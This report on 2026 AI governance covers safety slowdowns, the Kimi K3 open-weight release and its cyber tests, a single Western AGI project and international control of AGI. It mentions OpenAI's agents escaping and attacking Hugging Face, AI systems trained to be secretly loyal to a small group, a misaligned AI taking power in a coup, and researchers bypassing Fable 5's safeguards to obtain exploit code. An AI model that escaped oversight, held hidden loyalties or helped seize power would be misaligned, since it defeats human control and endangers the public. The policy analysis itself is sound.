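A slowdown needs outside evaluators who can check data centers from the inside. As The New Indian Express points out, satellites can count missiles, but a data center training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Cartels also need to catch cheats, so verification alone doesn't distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel. It matters more what the evaluators check and whom they tell. An evaluator could report to a regulator that a company had failed a safety test without telling its rivals what the model can do or when it will go on sale. A public body could also choose the evaluators and pay them from fees on the whole industry, so that no company could reward an evaluator for being lenient.

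Public terms would let outsiders see whether the companies had restricted more than safety requires. A limit on training models that can escape their test environment is clearly related to safety, unlike a limit on cheap subscriptions or on the number of new customers. The terms would also have to specify what triggers a slowdown and who decides when it ends, which the companies' 2026 calls for a pause did not do. Publishing the terms would make collusion harder to hide, but it would not make the agreement legal, as the *Buist* plaintiffs' reliance on public statements shows.

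How the companies use the money they save would also help show why they slowed down. A company that spends less on training during a slowdown could put the savings into alignment and security, and Anthropic's transfer of 100 employees suggests it has begun to do so. If the companies instead raised prices and kept the difference, the cartel explanation would become much more convincing.

The way a slowdown ends may be the best test of whether it is a safety agreement or a cartel. Suppose two developers fail the same safety test, and one fixes the problem in four weeks while the other needs twelve. Under a safety agreement, the faster developer could resume once an evaluator had confirmed the fix, and a newcomer that passed the test could start work at once. A cartel would make the faster developer and the newcomer wait for the slowest member. An end date would add some protection, because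 the companies would have to justify any extension in public instead of letting the restriction continue by default.

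## Kimi K3 and the case for spreading AI through open models

A joint slowdown by a few American companies could achieve little if another company published a comparable model for anyone to download. In July 2026, Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, came fairly close to doing that with Kimi K3, launching the model on July 16 and publishing its weights, or trained parameters, on July 27. Supporters of open models hope that releases like this will loosen a few companies' control over AI. Opponents worry that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

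### A model near the frontier

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model at its release. Moonshot acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Chen (2026), in *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*, reports that Vals AI, an outside tester, ranked K3 second behind Fable 5, while Artificial Analysis found it comparable to the slightly older GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

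K3 may be less useful in practice than these rankings suggest. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* called the early verdict on its real-world performance "meh."

Anyone can download K3, but few people can run it at home. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Most users therefore rent access from a company that hosts the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted seven such companies on the day Moonshot published the weights. The license requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, so Moonshot still sets some terms for companies that obey licenses, although criminals can ignore those terms.

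### What the safety tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3's hacking abilities before the weights came out. They used a benchmark of 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table combines figures from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

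| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the vulnerability benchmark | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities that gave the model full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one might be harder to break into.

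K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but the public versions have them on. An ordinary user might therefore get more help with an attack from K3 than from a closed model that is much better at hacking. The institutes published their findings on July 23, and Moonshot released the weights four days later, as planned.

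In a private audit that followed in August, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested K3 for dishonesty, dangerous knowledge and resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards. He compared Moonshot's own service, which has a filter, with the published weights running on another company's hardware without one. He also turned off step-by-step reasoning when testing the published weights, so either change could explain any difference in the results.

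### The case for spreading AI

Agarwal did not need Moonshot's permission to test K3 without its filter, whereas METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited it in. If outsiders can run a model themselves, its developer can't shut them out for reaching conclusions it dislikes. But outsiders can't learn from the weights how a company behaves while it trains its next model. For example, they could not have learned from any downloaded model that OpenAI's agents had escaped in July.

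Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 270 companies and organizations, urges the US government not to restrict open-weight models too early. K3's debut set off the campaign behind the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter argues that open models give customers more control, increase competition and let many researchers find and fix weaknesses. It also warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that concentrating advanced AI in a few of them creates "single points of failure."

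Open weights solve part of that problem, because if one company hosting K3 shuts down, its customers can move to another. But every copy of K3 has the same flaws, so a weakness in the original could cause thousands of products to fail at once, which is known as a common-cause failure. Moonshot could not repair the copies on other people's computers.

Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that Nvidia and Dell sell hardware for running them, and that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed within days, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline. All three companies still depend on selling access to closed models. Google and OpenAI gave up little by signing,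 since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model.

Sam Altman of OpenAI made a more political argument on a podcast in August. He worried that a handful of companies or people might control AI and leave everyone else without a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). He thought fear of losing control of AI could lead to this, because frightened people would accept concentrated power in exchange for protection. He had gone further on another podcast, saying that whenever humanity has traded liberty for safety, "it's been a long-term net loss," News Anyway reported. Nuclear licensing is a counterexample, because it limits who may run a reactor and few people would prefer a world where anyone could.

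OpenAI keeps its best models closed, although it published two smaller open-weight models in 2025. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape." OpenAI wants many people to use AI, but it hasn't offered them control over its most powerful systems. This is consistent with what its founders agreed in 2016, which was to become less open as AI advanced.

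### Earlier arguments and a research commons

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organization fast.ai, argued for openness and against proposals to license developers of powerful models in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He thought licensing would give a few companies and officials full use of the technology while everyone else got restricted versions. If AI became powerful enough to threaten civilization, he argued, the people with full access would be powerful enough to dominate everyone else. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses of AI, and he trusted a well-equipped society to defend itself against the few people who meant harm.

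More capable AI strengthens both Howard's argument and the argument against it. A model that could make its owner a dictator could presumably also help a terrorist kill millions. Whether to publish it depends partly on whether many well-meaning users can stop a few dangerous ones.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, addressed this problem in *My Techno-Optimism*, also from 2023. He shared Howard's fear of concentrated power, but instead of speeding up every technology equally, he proposed giving priority to those that favor defense, such as secure software and better protection against airborne disease. In nine informal polls of his Twitter followers, majorities preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting any single group monopolize it. His followers aren't a representative sample, but their answers show that someone can oppose both a monopoly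 on AI and a race to build it.

Konwinski's more recent proposal, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, would spread research without necessarily releasing every model to everyone. He complains that a few private companies decide who can work at the frontier, and cites an Anthropic policy that could have silently worsened Claude's answers for users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a research commons, where scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power and access to leading models.

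A commons like this could support safety research that companies have little reason to fund, and its scientists would not depend on a frontier developer for their jobs. Konwinski admits that the commons would not match the largest companies' budgets, so its researchers might never test their ideas on systems as powerful as those companies have. He rejects "openness at all costs" but doesn't explain who would decide whether to publish something dangerous. The commons could share such work only with vetted researchers, but that is the kind of decision he objects to companies making.

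### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why it can be dangerous to let many people make such decisions separately, even if they all mean well. Suppose several scientists have each worked out how to make a virus deadlier, and any of them could publish the method. Each will publish if they think it would do more good than harm, but each makes some error in estimating this. Publication then depends on the most optimistic scientist, and the more scientists there are, the more likely it is that the highest estimate is much too high.

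The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. As an invented example, suppose that publication would do the world 1 unit of net harm, and that each developer's estimate follows a normal distribution around the truth with a standard deviation of 1. Any one developer then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is 58% with five developers and over 99.9% with fifty. If five developers instead averaged their estimates and all followed the result, the chance of publication would be 1.3%.

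Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the curse. People who could act alone can discuss the decision and pool what they know. If they can't talk, each should lower their own estimate of the action's value, because anyone who acts alone is probably the most optimistic. They can also defer to what most of the group would want.

They also point out the opposite problem. When any one person can block a step, the most pessimistic person decides, and good steps don't happen. A rule requiring every frontier developer to approve an open release could therefore keep useful models from the public.

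The curse concerns people with good intentions, but the risk of a reckless or malicious act also grows with the number of actors. If each actor has an independent probability *p* of a reckless act, the chance that at least one of *n* actors commits one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 5%, this is about 23% for five actors and 92% for fifty.

Independence means that one actor's recklessness doesn't change the likelihood of another's. Real actors use the same models, follow the same news and feel the same competitive pressure, so their reckless acts may be correlated. If all fifty always did the same thing, the chance that at least one would be reckless would stay at 5%. If about half of each actor's risk came from a shared cause, that chance would be about 14% for five actors and 73% for fifty.

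The calculation also gives every actor the same 5% chance, which would be far too high for most people who download K3. A hospital that runs it to keep patient records private poses little danger. But Moonshot does not choose who downloads the weights, and very small individual risks can add up. If 5,000 people each had an independent 0.1% chance of a reckless act, the chance of at least one would exceed 99%. The harm from that act would depend on the model's abilities and on other people's defenses.

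More suppliers can help defenders by the same arithmetic. Suppose a security team needs help analyzing an attack, and each AI supplier's filter has an independent 60% chance of refusing. With one supplier, the team would get no help 60% of the time, but with five, this would fall to 8%. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July, when it had to use an open-weight model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents.

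### Releases that nobody can recall

A company can withdraw a closed model if it turns out to be dangerous. Chen reported that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models over security concerns in June 2026, a month before K3's launch. No government could do this with K3. If someone discovered that K3 could help design a pathogen, Moonshot could change the version it hosts, but the downloaded copies would still work. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses that people can modify weights without oversight from any authority.

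The open letter concedes that modified versions of open models are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. In a statement from Anthropic, Dario Amodei replied that this might not work for biology. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine can take years. The letter's argument is stronger for software, because a company can fix a vulnerability once and send the fix to all its customers, though a hospital or a small town may take months to install it.

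Amodei calls open-weight models a public good when they lack dangerous abilities, and he does not want to ban them. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop companies from large-scale distillation of rivals' models (training their own models on the rivals' outputs). The chip and distillation measures would help Anthropic's business, but mandatory testing would restrict Anthropic too. Testing before release is especially valuable for open models because their developers can't recall the weights afterward, though the tests would have to cover Chinese developers too.

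Moonshot took a voluntary step in this direction with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed hacking-related material from the training data, saying it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the new model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these precautions. But the restricted model was still much better at hacking than K3, which Moonshot had published in July. K3 had scored only 33.3% on the same test, kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported.

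Moonshot also reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7% on that test. Attackers could download DeepSeek's model instead, so Moonshot's restraint kept little from them, which is the practical difficulty with relying on each publisher's judgment. Moonshot's aim would also let its open models become more dangerous whenever a competitor's model raised the frontier.

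### How far behind are open models?

If open models stay behind closed ones, defenders have some time to prepare for each new ability. Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July, UK AISI put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the most recent advances by closed ones, but concluded that defenders "have a short window to prepare," as quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. The two organizations used different tests, so we can't conclude that the lag had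 started to grow.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for. It found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so Epoch's four months could be closer to eight. But some companies that host open models run them badly, which would make the models look worse in private tests than they really are.

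K3.1 Pro appears to have narrowed the gap between open models and the leader. According to kv.by, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, three points below the top model, Claude Opus 5.5, while the previous best open model had trailed by 12. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4. If the ranking holds up in everyday use, four months could already overstate the lag in general ability.

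The lag protects people only if they can use the time. Four months may be enough to repair the most important software, but it is far too short to prepare for a new kind of biological attack. Once an ability is dangerous, the harm it could do matters more than the length of the lag. An open model that trails the frontier by six months could still be the first that a terrorist group can use without being monitored.

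### New developers or only new users?

The arguments about concentration apply differently to developers and users, so it matters which of them an open release adds. A new frontier developer gives its rivals another reason to race and might lose control of a system in training, whereas someone who runs K3 to summarize documents does neither.

K3's release mostly added users of AI rather than developers. Companies can download the weights and adapt the model to their own needs, but training a better one still takes enormous computing power and expertise. Moonshot also published some of the software it uses to train and run models, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. That could help smaller developers, though they would still need chips. Scientific American reported that Moonshot itself was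 so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch.

Moonshot had already become a developer by training its own models. People disagree about how independent it is from the American companies. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude explains some of K3's ability but far from all of it, and Semafor noted that some experts doubt the White House's claim that Moonshot distilled Fable. If followers like Moonshot rely heavily on distillation, a slowdown at the American companies would slow them too, but otherwise they could use the slowdown to overtake those companies.

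Users can still cause incidents without training anything. A company that downloaded the weights could run thousands of agents without monitoring them. It would not have to report to Moonshot if any escaped, and Moonshot could not stop the agents.

Open models also have little effect on the decisions that most worry critics of concentration. K3 gave Moonshot's customers an alternative to American suppliers, but it didn't give anyone a say in whether OpenAI resumes training after an accident. Konwinski's research commons would come closer to giving outsiders a say if its scientists could examine frontier systems before release and publish their findings, but the companies would have to grant them access or a government would have to require it.

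## The proposal for a single Western AGI project

The US government could merge all Western AGI development into one project, or close every project except the leading one. This would be the opposite extreme from publishing a model's weights, which spreads AI about as widely as possible. The single project would be essentially American, because the leading Western developers are American.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites this as a sign that the government may want more control over AI development. While the commission wanted to win a race, other people who favor a single Western project hope that a developer with no Western rivals could slow down when AI becomes dangerous. They also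 hope that the government could protect the project's models better than companies can.

The president might be able to force a merger under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the supply of essential materials. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a government project could take so many chips that nobody else could train a frontier model, even if the companies stayed in private hands. People disagree about whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

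*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how merging Western AGI projects into one would affect racing, the theft of models and the concentration of power. It was published by Forethought, which studies how society could manage the arrival of very advanced AI. Its authors describe it as a rough research note. The paper argues that rising costs don't make a merger inevitable. If, to use invented figures, AGI cost $300 billion to develop and brought in $1 trillion, two companies could each pay the full cost, split the revenue and still make $200 billion apiece.

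### Racing at home and with China

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no rivals takes every precaution. Forethought expects a smaller benefit from a merger, because teams inside the project could still race one another. The government could also reduce racing between separate companies by regulating them, and competing companies have some reason to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and sell safer products. Forethought concludes that one project would mean less racing in the West, but "maybe not a lot less."

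This conclusion depends on regulation that the United States does not yet have. New York dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and the leading companies weakened their own promises to pause. If limits on AI companies stay this weak, a merger would reduce racing by more than Forethought expects.

The project's effect on racing with China depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 31. If pooling the companies' chips brought the American date forward to 18 months, the project would have 13 months instead of 7 to stop and test its system without being overtaken. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 the five leading American developers together were using about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. But they needed much of that to serve customers, so the project could not use all of it for training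 unless it shut down their products.

Forethought can't tell whether a merger would make the race with China more or less intense. China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps faster than the United States could, or by trying to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off chip supplies. The merged American project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than competing companies. And if politicians had created it to beat China, they might find it harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead.

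Readers of the note disagreed about how much a merger would slow AI down. One considered this the most important question and expected a massive slowdown. That reader cited fusion energy, saying that researchers on many projects were learning quickly in the 1960s until the field centralized and progress became very slow. Another reader replied that fusion had probably stalled because the necessary materials and electronics did not exist yet. One author accepted that a delay could give researchers more time to solve alignment, but did not want bureaucracy to cause it, because bureaucracy would also make the project less competent.

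The merger's supporters have conflicting aims. The commission wanted a single project to speed up AI development in the United States, while some people worried about alignment would welcome one to slow it down.

### Protecting models from theft

Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without its developer's safeguards. A merger would leave fewer security systems to break into, and perhaps fewer models to protect. The project would also have more money than any one company and access to the government's best security. Government help could make a big difference because, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, the RAND Corporation, a research organization, found that companies may be unable to stop theft by a determined state on their own.

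But a single project would be a more tempting target, so attackers might strike harder and earlier, before its defenses were ready. If it grew large enough, its many employees and buildings would give spies more ways in than several smaller projects would. The government could also improve security without a merger, by protecting several companies at once or requiring them to meet high security standards. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to keep models from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to attack a single one.

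One reader used invented numbers to argue for merging. Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of stealing a model from a single project. With three projects, they would have to divide their effort, which might lower their chance at each to 33%. They would still have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. By the same arithmetic, three projects would be safer than one only if the chance at each fell below about 21%.

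The 70% figure assumes that the three defenses fail independently. If the government gave all three projects the same security system, the chance of any theft could be as low as 33%, but one successful attack could expose all three models. A shared testing contractor could create the same risk.

### More projects, more gambles

One reader of Forethought's note raised a broader objection, that every additional project is a separate gamble. The reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems. The reader thinks it is easier to destroy humanity than to protect it, so a single misaligned system could be catastrophic even if another developer had built an aligned one three months earlier.

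The argument holds even if nobody races, though racing would add to the danger. The problem also differs from the unilateralist's curse, because all the developers could judge the risk correctly and still, together, take it too many times.

However, a single project can make several draws. If it trained ten dangerous models in succession, each with a 5% risk, the total risk would be about 40%. The reader's preferred project would inspect each system, use any aligned ones for alignment research, and train nothing more powerful until it was confident of the result. A merger makes this restraint easier but doesn't guarantee it.

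One of the note's authors replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that one success could help everyone. A responsible developer might find a solution and share it. The developer might also produce convincing evidence that standard training makes AI systems seek power, which would change how every other developer and regulator behaved. The author would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than a single project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

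If each project independently has a 40% chance of solving alignment, then with five projects there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds and a 99% chance that at least one fails. The choice between one project and five then depends on whether a safe AI system can contain an unsafe one. The author thought it could for the next few years, but that it might not once AI could design world-ending weapons.

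The reader doubted that companies would give a solution to their competitors, because it would be valuable intellectual property. The reader also argued that regulation strict enough to control every developer would amount to centralization. The author disagreed, saying that several companies under one regulator would still be separate centers of power.

### How a small group could seize power

A merger could also make it easier for the project's leaders to seize power. Today, anyone who wants to take over a country needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and those people can refuse. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

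One route is a military coup carried out by AI. A government might buy military systems that obey the head of state instead of the law. A company or country with much better hacking abilities could take control of another's systems. Or a developer could train systems to be secretly loyal to one person or a small group. Those systems would behave normally until that person or group needed them.

A group could also gain power more gradually. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would depend less on its citizens and have less reason to serve them. People who relied on AI for advice might receive subtly biased answers that made it harder to notice what was happening and organize against it.

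AI could make such a regime unusually hard to remove. Strikes and uprisings wouldn't work if AI replaced workers and soldiers. AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator died. A regime that controlled the whole world would also have no foreign rivals.

Mature democracies almost never suffer coups, so past experience suggests that the risk is low. The argument that AI could raise this risk depends on AI becoming good enough to replace the people whose cooperation a coup now requires. 80,000 Hours admits that power might stay distributed if AI's abilities level off or competitors keep up with the leader.

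A merger would weaken some of the forces that keep power distributed. Forethought points out that competing companies have to sell their best systems to keep customers, while a single project could reserve its best systems for its own use. A single project would probably also be closer to the government than several companies would, since there is only one president to work with. That closeness would make the government and the developer less able to check each other.

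A single project would also make secret loyalties in AI systems harder to detect. An outsider trying to detect one needs technical expertise, a reason to look and probably an AI system almost as capable as the one under suspicion. Rival developers have all three, but a merger would turn their experts into employees of the project. The remaining outside critics would have weaker AI systems, and the project's own reviewers might have to use models that shared the loyalty they were looking for. If each independent team had a 30% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, the chance that at least one of five teams would find it would be 83%.

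That example overstates the benefit of competition, because rivals normally can't inspect each other's weights or training data. A few auditors with full access might find more hidden loyalties than five rivals who could only query the finished model. But if the government ran the only project, it might also appoint the auditors. Competition can also make hidden loyalties easier to install, since a chief executive in a close race has an excuse for skipping checks.

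80,000 Hours takes seriously the argument that a sole developer would reduce the risks from racing and misuse. But the struggle to become the sole developer might lead others to take desperate risks. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a report about how a small group could use AI to seize power, wrote that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI to carry it out, and that a misaligned AI could then take power for itself.

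### "Very unclear," but probably bad

Forethought considers it "very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad," but its best guess is that a merger is "probably net bad" because of the risks from concentrated power. It suggests ways to limit those risks, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or banning the project from lobbying and buying media companies. But Forethought had seen no plan that seemed nearly strong enough. Unlike a company with rivals, a government monopoly would not have to serve its customers to survive, so it could abandon a policy of sharing access.

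Their best guess also depends on their estimate of the risk that misalignment ends in disaster, which they put below 10%, lower than many people do. They also thought regulation could prevent much of the harm from racing. Someone who expected a 50% risk from each project, and little help from regulators, could accept most of their analysis and still want a merger, because the urn argument would matter more to that person than the danger of a coup.

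The authors thought that getting a good version of either arrangement mattered more than choosing between one project and several. They therefore recommended work that would help in both cases, such as better protection against theft and ways to prevent secret loyalties.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a single project safer if the government creates one, without arguing for or against creating it. She interviewed experts on AI safety and governance and proposed seven features for such a project.

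| Feature | What the project would do | What it would have to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | Report at regular intervals, when training grows by a set amount and when a listed ability appears | Leaders hear of dangers in time, and staff can object without punishment |
| Pause protocols | Let any technical employee halt training, with senior approval for longer pauses | A halt takes effect at once, and work resumes only with evidence of safety |
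| Board oversight | Give civilian technical experts legal power over training and internal use | Members understand the risks, and project leaders can't overrule them |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team check safety practices and another estimate the chance of catastrophe | Neither team shades its findings to suit the project |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals' progress and plan for crises, including a coup from within | Leaders don't race against an imaginary rival |
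| Verification project | Develop ways to check compliance with a treaty, such as controls built into chips | Rival states can trust an agreement to slow down |
| Automated research plan | Limit how much AI may speed up AI research | People can still review what the AI does |

Many of the details come from other dangerous fields. The emergency reporting channel follows a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to alert the president. Within a year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The pause rule resembles Toyota's, which lets any worker on the production line stop the line by pulling a cord. A similar rule for tests might have helped at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

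The board would vote before each large training run, after the first stage of training, before the project used a model internally, and before it gave a model more access. Continuing would require a supermajority. For each vote, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. During the Manhattan Project, by contrast, scientists could only advise the committee that considered how to use the bomb.

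A single project would have one advantage here, since it could set one limit for all Western development and would have no Western rival as a reason to weaken it. It would still face competition from China, which is why Hastings-Woodhouse wants separate staff to judge how close China is. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that inaccurate reports of German and Soviet progress had made their own work less cautious.

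The safety case is the most difficult guarantee to meet. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write a complete one for systems much more advanced than today's. Under its own rules, the project would therefore have to delay AGI until researchers made scientific breakthroughs, and she thinks it should accept this. But Congress would have funded the project to reach AGI first, so its leaders would be under pressure to accept a weaker case.

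The features also offer limited protection against a coup. Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves concentration of power out of her paper, although she recommends preparing for an internal power grab. She suggests that the president choose the board's members and the Senate confirm them, much as the United States appoints its nuclear safety overseers. Such a board would help against rogue staff or a reckless project director, but less against a president whose party controlled the Senate.

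### Sharing control among countries

Foreign governments could provide a check that doesn't depend on American politics. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses the example of Intelsat, which the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, but important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. That let the Americans go ahead without the Europeans if Canada, Japan and Australia all agreed.

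The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite network alone, but it shared control because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, and a new agreement in 1973 capped the American share of votes at 40%. Intelsat is a promising precedent because a dominant country gave up some power and kept its word. But controlling AGI might give the United States the means to overpower its partners, which controlling communications satellites did not.

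Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a draft treaty based on this history and tentatively concludes that such a project would be feasible and desirable. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and stop anyone else in their countries from training frontier models without the project's approval. Other countries, including China, could join later.

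The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

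The two-thirds vote requirement might not restrain the United States much. Companies could own shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and the count excluded their shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds without any other country. The stronger check is the rule that at least six of the nine founders must agree.

The plan also includes physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centers. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could use them unless six founders agreed. These safeguards would partly protect against a powerful project ignoring its rules, since an American president could not simply take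 the model. But more participants would give spies more targets, and shared decisions might be slow in an emergency.

Including more countries in the project would increase the number of people whose safety is considered, but not by much. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, and the nine founders together have about 9%. If each government cared about all its own citizens and no one else, the project's members would still ignore more than 90% of the people a worldwide disaster could kill. For decisions that need only a simple majority, the only government that would have to agree is that of the United States, which represents just the 4%.

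Forethought concedes that the membership is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but doubts that the United States would accept anything broader. A UN-led project would be more legitimate, but the Security Council could deadlock over it. Under the draft treaty, non-member countries that followed the project's rules would receive a share of the profits, access to some of its models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. However, they could not stop the project from taking a risk they thought was too high.

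## The United States, China and the countries without a say

A Western AGI project would answer to few of the people it could harm, as do the governments of the United States and China, which lead AI development today. The two countries together have about 21% of the world's population. If each government cared only about its own citizens, the two would ignore nearly four-fifths of the people a worldwide disaster could kill.

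Real governments may also care about foreigners, or take precautions to protect their own citizens that happen to protect everyone. Several American and Chinese decisions in 2026 show the extent to which the two governments did either.

### Who lost access in June

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending against hacking, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. This was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according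 to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The order did not explain the danger in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

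Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, but an outside expert agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She said the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report," according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended putting national security first. She wrote that some things matter more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation," as quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

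Davies listed America's allies among those who needed protection, but the order also covered their citizens. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and Anthropic mentions no exception for the institute's staff in its account of the order.

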